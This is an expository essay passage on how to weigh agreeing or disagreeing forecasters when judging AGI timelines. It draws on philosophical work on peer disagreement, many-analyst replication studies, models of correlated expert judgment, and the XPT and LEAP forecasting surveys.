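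If the second friend had also got $42, the first should have become more confident in his answer, because a slip in his arithmetic would have been less likely, even though he would have learned nothing new about the bill. Conciliationists answer the charge of double counting in the same way. If a colleague reads the METR chart as the reader does, the reader is less likely to have misread it, though the colleague has added no measurement of AI progress.

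### Kelly's later view

Kelly, who had earlier been sceptical, came to accept part of this. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), he held that a peer's opinion typically bears on the disputed question, even for someone who has all the same evidence.

His main example is a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture. The proof is sound, and she is rightly almost certain of it. A colleague studies it carefully and tells her it is unsound. She then consults more colleagues separately, and every one of them rejects it. It would be unreasonable for her to remain almost certain after all of these rejections, so she must become a little less confident after the first one. Otherwise she could begin each new consultation as confident as she was at the start. The colleagues' opinions are misleading evidence because the colleagues are wrong, but she cannot be certain that they are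 wrong.

Kelly still rejected the equal weight view. Suppose the shared evidence supports 20%. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, while a peer misreads it and says 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, and the same would be true if the evidence had supported 80%. Kelly found it implausible that the evidence should stop mattering entirely once people have stated their opinions of it. On his total evidence view, what they should believe depends on the evidence and on both opinions, so here both should say something between 20% and 50%.

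Kelly pressed the point with a case in which two peers nearly agree. The evidence supports 30%, but one peer reads it as 70% and the other as 90%. If they split the difference, they arrive at 80%, which on the equal weight view is now the reasonable opinion for them to hold. Kelly doubted that two people could make a bad reading reasonable just by sharing their opinions. But he accepted that if many reliable people independently made the same mistake, which is unlikely but possible, each of them could reasonably believe the result. The evidence stays the same as more opinions are added, so the opinions eventually outweigh it.

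The number of people who agree has this effect only if they reach their views independently. Kelly borrowed an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Students who believe something because their teacher believed it add no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion. Hartry Field pointed out to Kelly that two people's answers also count as one if we know that they will respond to the evidence in the same way, even if neither influenced the other.

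Kelly also replied to Elga that the total evidence view doesn't allow a person to be 70% confident, in every disagreement, that the other person is mistaken. How confident she may be depends on the evidence in each case. If she really has read the evidence better most of the time, and has recognised this, she can reasonably conclude that she is the better judge. This reply avoids Elga's absurdity but offers little help in practice. Kelly conceded that a person who dismisses good arguments out of dogmatism may feel just like a person who dismisses bad ones. A forecaster who is sure that her colleagues have misread the chart can't tell from that feeling whether she is being dogmatic.

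*A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* calls Kelly's challenge ingenious but still holds that something close to equal weight must be correct, while *More hope for conciliationism* reports that the conciliatory view has been received largely negatively. One objection is that the conciliatory view undermines itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, observed that many peers reject the equal weight view, so anyone who holds it must become less confident in it. But this threatens only the strict view. Someone who gives peers' opinions modest weight can do the same for the critics' opinions and keep her position. For AGI forecasts, it is enough that an independent reading that matches one's own is some reason for confidence, which Kelly's later view and the conciliatory view both support.

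### Whether a judgment replaces the evidence behind it

Weatherson's 2009 paper looked for the assumption that divides the two sides, and started with a person's judgment of her own evidence. A forecaster studies the chart and judges that AGI by 2032 is likely. She now has the chart, and she also knows that a sensible person, namely herself, drew this conclusion from it. If she counts both, she seems to count the chart twice. If she counts only one, she has to choose between two principles:

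- The evidence screens off the judgment. Once she has the chart, the fact that she drew a conclusion from it adds nothing.
- The judgment screens off the evidence. Once she has drawn her conclusion, the chart adds nothing to it.

A judgment could make evidence redundant, and something similar happens in detective work. Fingerprints at a crime scene are evidence of guilt because they show that the suspect was there. Once the detective knows the suspect was there, the fingerprints no longer matter. Perhaps we can likewise set charts aside once we have used them to reach a judgment.

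Weatherson argued that the equal weight view needs judgments to screen off evidence, meaning that the evidence adds no further support once the judgment based on it is counted. If they do, a forecaster whose peer disagrees about a chart they have both read has one judgment on each side and should be undecided. If they don't, she can also count the chart, which supports whoever read it correctly.

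Weatherson then argued that judgments don't screen off evidence, because the principle that they do leads to a regress. If the forecaster's judgment replaces the chart, she can form a new judgment based on the first, which replaces that one, and so on until she has no evidence left. A defender might answer that a rational person makes only judgments she would still endorse after reflecting on them, so the later judgments never change anything. Weatherson's counterexample was someone who predicts baseball games and knows that he is slightly overconfident. When he says 75%, the right figure is 73%, and when he says 73%, the right figure is 71%. This correction leaves only 0%, 50% and 100% unchanged, but the sensible forecast for a strong team playing a weak one at home is clearly somewhere between 50% and 100%.

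The regress is a good reason for a forecaster not to treat her own conclusion as a substitute for the chart, but it doesn't show that she should ignore other people's conclusions. Weatherson himself included the peer's judgment when he listed the evidence a person has when a peer disagrees.

The two principles have opposite implications for a reader who has the chart and hears that five forecasters agree about it. If the chart screens off their judgments, she should ignore them. If their judgments screen off the chart, she should count six judgments, theirs and her own, and give the chart no further weight, since that would count it twice. Neither principle suits every reader, because how much to take from the five depends on how unsure the reader remains about the chart's meaning after studying it. Someone who barely understands the chart gets almost nothing from it that the forecasters'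 judgments don't already give her, while a METR researcher who has worked on the measurements for years learns little from those judgments. Most readers are somewhere in between.

### One reasonable answer or several

The discussion so far has assumed that someone can read the evidence correctly or incorrectly. The uniqueness thesis is a precise version of this assumption. On this view, for any body of evidence and any claim, exactly one level of confidence is rational. Permissivists hold that more than one can be. In Bayesian terms, uniqueness means that only one prior is rational. Kelly described this as too strict for most Bayesians, even those who think that some priors are unreasonable.

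He gave a simple case for permissivism. Two people share all their evidence, but one is 70% confident in a claim and the other is slightly less confident. Each had already recognised that the other's level of confidence would also be reasonable, so it is hard to see why either should change their confidence when they meet.

Roger White made the best-known case for uniqueness. He argued that if some rational people believe a claim and others believe its opposite on the same evidence, then weighing that evidence gives a person no better chance of reaching the truth than taking a pill that is equally likely to produce a true or a false belief. Weatherson answered that someone who has weighed the evidence has reasons for her belief, can defend it, and knows what would make her give it up. The comparison with the pill works only if her judgment has replaced those reasons. White's argument also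 involves opposite conclusions, so it is weak against a permissivist who thinks only that probabilities of 60% and 70% can both be reasonable.

If uniqueness is true and five competent forecasters independently arrive at 70%, 70% is probably close to the one rational figure, and a reader who arrived at 40% has probably made a mistake. If permissivism is true, their agreement might show only that 70% is a reasonable figure and that the five started from similar priors. A reader with a different but equally reasonable prior wouldn't need to adopt theirs.

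A reader could still learn from how far the evidence moved the forecasters. Suppose one started at 10% and another at 40%, and both are now at 70%. The first has multiplied her odds by 21 and the second by only 3.5, so they disagree by a factor of six about how strong the evidence is, although they report the same probability. A reader who started at 20% would move to 84% by applying the first factor and to 47% by applying the second. Forecasters can also agree about the evidence but report different probabilities. If both had multiplied their odds by six, they would now be at 40% and 80%. If permissivism is right, then, a reader has to compare forecasters' starting points as well as their final forecasts to know whether they read the evidence in the same way.

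### Multiplying two forecasts of 70%

If two people are each 70% confident that AGI will arrive by 2032, the natural way to combine their opinions is to average them, which gives 70%. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, objected that averaging can never treat agreement as evidence, since the average of two equal numbers is the same number. They called it synergy when opinions support each other so strongly that the result is more extreme than any of them. For two people with probabilities p and q, they proposed this rule:

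new probability = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

This is the same as multiplying the two people's odds. Two forecasts of 70% each have odds of 7 to 3, so the combined odds are 49 to 9, or a probability of 84%.

The rule follows from Bayes's theorem under a simple assumption about the other person's reliability. Suppose she rounds her probability to the nearest tenth. If the claim is true, the chance that she reports 10% is 1/55, the chance that she reports 20% is 2/55, and so on up to 10/55 for 100%. If the claim is false, the chance that she reports 90% is 1/55, the chance that she reports 80% is 2/55, and so on up to 10/55 for 0%. She is then 7/3 times as likely to say 70% if the claim is true as if it is false, so a listener who hears 70% should multiply their own odds by 7/3. The rule also satisfies a form of equal weight, because the result would be the same if the two people swapped opinions.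 A conciliationist can therefore accept synergy and doesn't have to average.

Easwaran and colleagues designed this basic version for people whose evidence is completely independent. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that, for opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. If both people have the same evidence, the rule counts it twice. When the METR chart supports 70% and two forecasters have both read it correctly, the right answer is still 70%, and the rule's answer of 84% counts the chart twice.

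Synergy can still be correct when people share evidence. Easwaran and colleagues use an example from Christensen in which a doctor calculates a drug dose and is 97% confident in her answer, leaving 3% for the chance that she miscalculated. A colleague calculates it independently and is 96% confident in the same dose. The first doctor should become more confident, and the rule gives 99.9%. Both doctors may well have the same information about the patient, but that information settles the dose. Their only doubt is about their own calculations, and they are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

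The right response to two forecasts of 70% depends on where the remaining 30% of doubt comes from. AGI forecasters are unsure both how to read the evidence and what will happen even given the right reading. Suppose each thinks there is a 75% chance that the chart, properly understood, supports an 80% probability of AGI by 2032, and a 25% chance that it supports only 40%, which averages to 70%. If they reached these views separately, and neither reading was more likely beforehand, their agreement raises the odds of the higher reading from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1. That raises the probability of AGI by 2032 to 76%.

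| Source of each forecaster's doubt | One forecaster | Two who agree | Five who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has separate evidence, correctly read | 70% | 84% | 99% |
| Shared evidence settles the question, but each may have miscalculated | 70% | 84% | 99% |
| Shared evidence leaves some doubt, and each may have misread it | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| Shared evidence supports 70%, and each is known to have read it correctly | 70% | 70% | 70% |

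The rule has another limitation, which matters for events that seemed unlikely at the start. It treats 50% as neutral, so a report of 50% has no effect and a report of 43% counts as evidence against the claim, even though 43% may be a large increase from where the forecaster started. If two forecasters both start at 20%, and each sees a separate piece of evidence that triples the odds, both will report 43%. The basic rule combines these reports into 36% because it counts the low starting point twice. The correct answer is 69%, because the two pieces of evidence together multiply the original odds of 1 to 4 by nine. Easwaran and colleagues have a more general version of the rule that allows a neutral point other than 50%.

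Conversation between forecasters can also lead to double counting, even if their original evidence was independent. In an example from the same paper, one person is at 80% and two others are at 60%. If she combines their original opinions with her own, she reaches 90%. But if the other two have already talked and both moved to 69%, applying the rule to each of them takes her to 95%, the same as if she had met four people at 60%.

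Easwaran and colleagues doubted that philosophers can say clearly what it means for two people to have the same evidence. They gave the example of two workers who sort male from female chicks by eye and can't explain how they do it. Looking at the same chick, one is 70% confident that it is male and the other is 90% confident. They may be responding to different visual cues. Two forecasters who look at the same chart may similarly draw on different memories of how past technologies developed, or of using AI models in their own work. If so, their agreement reflects some separate evidence as well as a second reading of the chart, and a reader who has only the chart can learn a little more from it than if the forecasters had used the chart alone.

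## How much people differ when they analyse the same data

The separate-judgment view depends on the claim that competent people who work separately on the same evidence often reach different conclusions. If they rarely did, a second forecaster who read a chart the same way as the first would add little. Researchers have tested this claim outside AI by giving many teams of analysts the same dataset and question.

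### Red cards in football

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues recruited 29 teams to find out whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Every team had the same records of 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of four countries and the red cards they had received from 3,147 referees.

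Each team's result was converted to an odds ratio, which is 1 if skin tone makes no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found significantly higher odds for players with darker skin, nine found no statistically significant effect, and none found a significant effect in the other direction.

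That range makes the teams look further apart than most of them were. Nineteen of the 29 estimates were between 1.2 and 1.5, and the highest had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so it ruled out very little. Still, someone who read only one team's report, chosen at random, would have had a 31% chance of picking a team that found no clear effect.

The teams chose their own statistical methods and which other facts about the players to adjust for, and they used 21 combinations of adjustments. Some adjusted for a player's club or league. One team leader noticed that this might explain why some teams had found no effect. The analysts then argued about whether the adjustment made sense, because the data gave each player's club when the records were compiled, not when he received the card.

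Silberzahn and colleagues looked for a simpler explanation of the spread but found none. Results varied about as much among the more expert teams as among the others. Teams whose methods fellow analysts rated highly reported much the same effects as teams with lower ratings. Team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data were not significantly related to their teams' results.

Some of the spread may have come from ambiguity in the question, which could mean "do players with darker skin get more red cards?" or "do referees treat otherwise similar players differently?" Answering the first doesn't require adjusting for a player's position, but answering the second probably does. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) argued in *One data set, many analysts* that avoidable pitfalls had contributed to the variability in studies of this kind.

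### Brain scans and opinion surveys

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions involving risk. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to a particular feature of the task. No two teams processed the data the same way, and their answers varied considerably.

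Before answering, each team produced maps of how strongly activity across the brain was related to the task. Even teams whose maps were highly correlated sometimes gave different answers. They still had to decide how strong a relation had to be to count, and where the region in question began and ended. Two AGI forecasters could similarly agree about a trend but disagree about what level of ability counts as AGI. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps from many teams, they found significant agreement about which regions were active.

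In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams used the same survey data from 31 countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Seventy-one teams produced numerical results, from 1,253 statistical models. A little over half of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17% were significantly positive. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data couldn't test it.

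Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 choices and characteristics, each shared by at least three teams, including statistical methods, expertise and prior beliefs. Together with the conditions of the study, these explained only 5% of the variation in the numerical results. The teams also differed in how they interpreted their numbers. The share of a team's own tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

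Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. They could choose among six survey questions, on subjects from jobs to housing, and several measures of immigration, so it would have been surprising if the results had not varied. He added that most of the estimates were close to zero and that the 95% figure combines differences between teams with differences among each team's own models. For differences between teams alone, the unexplained share was 82%. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had meant to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data they suspect are suitable for testing it.

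Engzell's objection weakens the study as evidence that people reach different answers to exactly the same question. But it matters less for AGI timelines, because forecasters also have to turn a loosely worded question into a precise one, and they don't all do it the same way.

### One hundred published studies

Organisers of many-team projects may have picked questions on which they expected disagreement. Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, reduced this problem by sampling 100 published studies from several disciplines. At least five researchers independently reanalysed the original data for one claim from each study, making 504 reanalyses in total.

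Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Effect sizes matched less often. On a standard scale (Cohen's d, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect), 34% were within 0.05 of the original and 57% were within 0.2. Researchers who rated themselves as more expert were no more likely to match the original.

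This is more agreement than the earlier studies might lead us to expect, at least about the direction of an effect. However, the reanalysts had access to the published paper, which may have led some of them to use similar methods. Others may have wanted to find something new.

All the reanalysts confirmed the original conclusion for 47% of the experiments but only 27% of the observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without controlling it. Charts of AI progress are closer to observational data, and forecasters must extrapolate beyond them to estimate a date for AGI, which none of these teams had to do. Forecasting AGI therefore probably leaves at least as much room for judgment as these studies did.

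### Different answers and independent errors

These studies support the claim that people read the same data differently, but they don't establish that the readers' errors are independent.

We can divide the error in a forecast into a shared part, which is the same for everyone, and a private part, which differs from person to person. The differences between forecasts depend only on the private part. Suppose ten forecasters have private errors of typically five years. If they share no error, the average of their forecasts will typically be off by about 1.6 years. If they also share an error of typically five years, the average will typically be off by about 5.2 years. The forecasts will be spread just as widely in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the spread whether there is a shared error.

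The red-card study may contain a shared error of this kind. The data didn't record how each player had behaved on the pitch. If players with darker and lighter skin behaved differently for reasons outside the data, every team that tried to measure referee bias would have been wrong in the same direction, and averaging 29 estimates wouldn't have removed the error. The analysts were aware of this, and at the end of the project most agreed that players with darker skin received more red cards but that the reason was unknown.

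In the brain-imaging study, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also ran markets in which researchers could bet on how many teams would report a significant finding for each question. Bettors overestimated these numbers, even when they had analysed the data themselves. The researchers therefore disagreed about what the scans showed but shared an error about what their colleagues would find.

In the study of 100 claims, the reanalysts unanimously confirmed the original conclusion for 34. If every reanalysis had independently had the same 74% chance of confirming it, five out of five would have done so for only about 22. One explanation is that some datasets are easier to interpret than others, in which case the reanalysts' errors could still be independent given the data. Another is that researchers with similar training favour similar methods, so they tend to be wrong together. We can't tell which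 explanation is right from the number of unanimous claims, because no one knows the correct answers.

### Why experts' judgments correlate

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) built a mathematical model of how similar two people's judgments will be when they use the same information. They measured similarity by correlation, which is 1 if the judgments rise and fall together perfectly from case to case and 0 if they have no linear relation.

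In the model, each judge sees a set of cues, such as the results of several medical tests, and takes a weighted average of them. The judge's estimate also includes some random noise, for example because the judge misreads a cue. Five quantities then determine the correlation between two judges:

- how strongly the cues correlate with each other
- how many cues there are
- how unequally each judge weights the cues
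- how similar the two judges' weights are
- how noisy each judge is, compared with the variation in the weighted average

Judges' estimates correlate more if the cues are more correlated or more numerous, or if the judges weight them more similarly. They correlate less if each judge weights the cues more unequally or if the judges are noisier. Broomell and Budescu compared the effect of a small change in the correlation between cues with the effects of small changes in the similarity and inequality of the weights. In most of the situations they considered, the correlation between cues mattered most.

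A case with two cues shows why. Judge A gives the first cue a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and Judge B does the reverse. Suppose that both cues vary equally, that c is the correlation between them, and that neither judge is noisy. The model then gives:

correlation between the judges = (0.32 + 0.68c) / (0.68 + 0.32c)

If the cues are uncorrelated, c is 0 and the judges correlate at 0.47. Their correlation is above 0 because each judge gives some weight to the other's favourite cue. If the cues correlate at 0.8, the judges correlate at 0.92, even though they still disagree completely about which cue is more important. With bell-shaped distributions, the judges would land on opposite sides of the average in about one case in three when the cues are uncorrelated, and about one in eight when the cues correlate at 0.8.

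For AGI timelines, the cues might be computing power, benchmark scores and the revenue of AI companies, and the cases might be successive months. More computing power tends to improve models, better models bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more computing power, so when one cue grows surprisingly fast in a given month, the others may often grow fast too. If so, a forecaster who relies mainly on benchmarks and one who relies mainly on revenue will tend to move their dates together. Their agreement won't show that they weigh the evidence the same way, or that either is right to prefer one cue.

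Disagreement between the judges may still reveal an error in the cues. If an error inflated the first cue by one unit and left the second alone, Judge A's estimate would rise by 0.8 and Judge B's by 0.2, and the gap between them would be a sign that something was wrong. If both cues were inflated by one unit, perhaps because a wave of investment had temporarily raised both, both estimates would rise by the same amount and no gap would appear.

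Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 people who played fantasy baseball, a game in which players pick teams of real athletes and score points from their statistics. The participants, in four groups, estimated the value of unnamed athletes from four or five statistics. The researchers used these estimates to work out how much weight each person gave each statistic, and measured noise by showing some athletes twice.

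| Number of cues | Average correlation between cues | Predicted correlation between judges | Observed correlation between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The model's predictions were in the right order and never off by more than 0.08. But this is a small test, and the predictions used weights and noise estimated from the same people's judgments. The correlation between cues also didn't determine agreement alone, since the judges whose cues correlated at 0.49 agreed more than those whose cues correlated at 0.61.

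### Another judge or another cue

Broomell and Budescu also compared adding a judge with adding a cue. In most of their calculations, adding a judge helped more. This seems to contradict the earlier conclusion that, after five forecasters agree, better evidence is worth more than a sixth forecaster.

The two results are about different things. Broomell and Budescu measured how much more accurate a group's average is than a typical member. A new cue that made every member more accurate might not change this ratio, although it would clearly be worth having. They also mostly assumed that a new cue would be as correlated with the old cues as those were with each other. Their result is a good reason to average the judgments of several noisy readers of the same evidence, but not a reason to stop looking for new evidence.

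The model also assumes that judges are unbiased. If every forecaster's date were ten years too early, the correlations between the dates would be the same as if the dates were right on average. Correlations between forecasts therefore can't reveal a constant shared error, which may be the error readers of AGI timelines most need to worry about.

### Correlated judgments and correlated errors

Broomell and Budescu cite a formula by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler for how many independent experts a group of J correlated experts is worth:

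equivalent number of independent experts = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two experts. If ρ is 0.6, five experts are worth about 1.5 independent ones, and adding more experts can't raise that above 1.7. If ρ is 0.2, five experts are worth 2.8 independent ones, and the limit is five.

Measured correlations between forecasters are often high. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many advertising pages the magazine would sell. Their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. By the formula, a correlation of 0.60 would make the 13 people equivalent to only 1.6 independent forecasters.

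But this can exaggerate how redundant experts are, because forecasts also correlate when they are accurate. Suppose five forecasters make independent errors that vary as much as the quantity they are forecasting. Their forecasts will correlate at 0.5 because all five track the truth. Putting 0.5 into the formula would count them as 1.7 forecasters, but they should count as five because their errors are independent. We need the correlation between the errors to find out how much error will average out.

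If two judges' estimates each correlate with the truth at 0.7, and their errors are otherwise unrelated, the estimates will correlate with each other at 0.49 (0.7 squared). In the cases Broomell and Budescu calculated with their model, the correlation between judges was never below the level that accuracy alone would produce in this way, and it was usually well above it. So when judges share cues, some of their similarity usually comes from shared error.

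### Forecasters who look at different parts of the evidence

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page distinguished generated signals from interpreted signals. A generated signal is the truth plus noise, like a thermometer reading. An interpreted signal is a prediction that someone makes by applying a model to certain features of the world. Hong and Page showed that interpreted signals are often not independent given the truth, although it is natural to assume that generated signals are.

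Suppose the date of AGI depends equally on two unrelated factors, computing power and new research ideas. AGI arrives early if both go well, late if both go badly, and in between if they split. One forecaster looks only at computing power and the other only at ideas, and each predicts "early" if their factor is going well and "late" if it is going badly. When the factors split, both forecasters are wrong, but in opposite directions. When the forecasters agree, both factors are going the same way, so in this simplified world their shared forecast must be right, even though either forecaster alone could be wrong.

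AGI forecasters with the same evidence could be in a similar position if they focused on different parts of it. Their agreement would then be stronger evidence than agreement between two people with independent noise. The advantage shrinks if the parts are correlated, as in the two-cue example, and disappears if everyone uses the same part.

### Experts' errors in the Delft database

Researchers need questions with known answers to measure whether experts make the same errors. Delft University of Technology keeps a database of studies in which panels of experts estimated uncertain quantities, including some whose true values the researchers knew or later learned.

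Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, checked every study in the database for correlations between different experts' judgments and among one expert's judgments on different questions. Correlations between experts were more common. In the studies that had them, methods of combining judgments that accounted for these correlations produced better forecasts than those that treated the experts as independent.

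Wilson's result is evidence against treating experts as independent by default, but it doesn't support counting a whole panel as one person. The methods that did better still combined several experts' judgments, and they adjusted for how much those judgments overlapped.

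## How AGI forecasters weigh the same models and charts

In the many-analyst studies, every team started from the same data and question. AGI forecasters choose what to read, often talk to each other, and rarely mean exactly the same thing by AGI, so it is harder to measure how much their judgments differ. But some have published the numbers behind their forecast dates, and a few have put different numbers into the same model.

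### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters spent four months answering questions about threats to humanity, including AI. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-range questions. Both groups stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their AGI dates are outdated, but how they reached them is still informative.

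Participants discussed their forecasts in teams, and the organisers gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the long-range questions, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards a forecaster for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. This gives her a reason to move her forecast towards the answer she expects from that group, even if she reads the evidence differently.

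The discussions didn't bring all the forecasters closer to agreement. One question asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests of ability. Hadshar reported in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) that the spread of the superforecasters' median dates shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two people could have caused the growth. The superforecasters' final forecast was 2060, and that of the experts from all fields was 2046.

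Some teams cited the same sources, Cotra's Bio Anchors report and Karnofsky's forecasts, as reasons to expect AGI sooner. Karnofsky had relied on Bio Anchors, so a team that treated the two as independent would have counted part of that model twice.

### Cotra's model with other people's numbers

Several tournament questions were close to inputs to Cotra's model: the price of computing power, the cost of the largest AI training run, and the rate at which algorithms improve. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023), Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into the model. She kept Cotra's estimate of how much computing power transformative AI would need, because the tournament hadn't asked about it.

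The biggest difference was over spending. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double every 2.5 years after 2025, while the superforecasters' answers implied a doubling every 8.4 years. If those rates held until 2050, spending would grow about a thousandfold on Cotra's forecast and about eightfold on the superforecasters'. The superforecasters also expected the price of computing power to halve every 4.1 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5.

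With Cotra's numbers, the model gives a 46% chance that the necessary computing power is affordable by 2050. With the superforecasters' numbers, it gives about 20% and an implied median for transformative AI of around 2090. (Hadshar's other article puts the median at about 2080, but 2090 fits the model's yearly probabilities better.) People who accepted the model's structure and its estimate of what AI would need could therefore still differ by forty years.

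After the tournament, the organisers asked participants directly about AGI and transformative AI. The table compares the superforecasters' median answers with the model's output.

| Superforecasters' forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% | 20.5% | not asked | 75% |
| Cotra's model with their computing forecasts | 3% | 20% | 35% | 60% |
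| AGI, asked directly in the later survey | not asked | not asked | 13% | not asked |
| Transformative AI, asked directly in the later survey | not asked | not asked | 3.8% | not asked |

The model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when it uses the superforecasters' own numbers. The superforecasters gave 3.8%, so they seem to have put little trust in the model. Hadshar thought they would probably have rejected its assumptions, judging by their comments during the tournament.

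However, the 3.8% refers to a different event. Cotra meant AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution, and her model estimates only when enough computing power will be affordable. The survey counted AI as transformative if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the economy as profoundly as such AI would. The same respondents thought AGI was more than three times as likely as transformative AI by 2070. So a large part of the gap between 35% and 3.8% could come from the different definitions, and we can't tell how much comes from distrust of the model.

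On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' direct answer for 2050 is almost the same as the model's output. So they seem to have trusted the model almost fully or hardly at all, depending on which question we use.

The groups also differed, since at most 31 of the 78 superforecasters who answered the later survey had made the computing forecasts. Individual answers weren't very stable either. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, while 38% agreed with the statement that AGI would arrive within fifty years, which is nearly the same claim. If changing the form of a question changes people's answers this much, some of the differences between forecasters are probably noise.

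The difference over inputs is better evidence of separate judgment, because the superforecasters and Cotra were forecasting roughly the same quantities. But anyone who changes only some of a model's inputs keeps the rest. Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the model went badly wrong on this input, because she assumed progress of 30% a year when it was actually about 200%. A forecaster who replaced her figures for hardware and spending but kept this one would have reached a different date and still shared her largest error.

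### The expert panel in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the institute published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

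The panel's definition of AGI is more precise than most. It requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, "more than 50% of LEAP panelists will agree" that AGI exists, and then the year they expected this to happen if it did. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

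Experts give AGI an even chance by 2050 only in the futures where the panel agrees before 2100. Multiplying the two answers gives an overall chance of 40% by 2050. If we draw a straight line between the published points, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

The question is also about when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which might be some time after it arrives. An earlier LEAP question had a more serious problem of this kind. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that forecasters were asked what percentage of panelists would describe progress as "rapid" in 2030, which is different from how likely rapid progress is. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects everyone to recognise it if it happens. Her best single guess for the percentage is close to zero, not 30. The AGI question avoids this problem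 because forecasters give the probability of an event.

The range from 2039 to 2065 describes how unsure the typical expert is. It doesn't measure how much experts disagree with each other, which is what matters for whether they judged the evidence separately. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation in forecasts. The experts had therefore not converged on one interpretation, but they also hadn't all read the same material.

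In another Wave 8 question, panelists did share a piece of evidence, because the survey told them that the longest METR time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, a few months away, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The groups differed more on when the horizon would reach eight hours, with medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

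The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile with a steady trend. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes 1.2 doublings, and so does going from 3.4 to 8, but the median expert allowed about eight months for the first and at least three years for the second. Perhaps experts expected progress to slow sharply, or perhaps few of them worked out what their answers implied. The answers reflect a considered judgment about the chart only if the first explanation is right.

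Panelists changed their answers in different directions over the nine months before Wave 8. The Forecasting Research Institute compared 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in summer 2025 and again in Wave 8. The question asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, not when AGI would arrive, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all the participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The same public AI news was available to everyone during those months, so either people drew opposite conclusions from it or many answers vary by a point for no particular reason.

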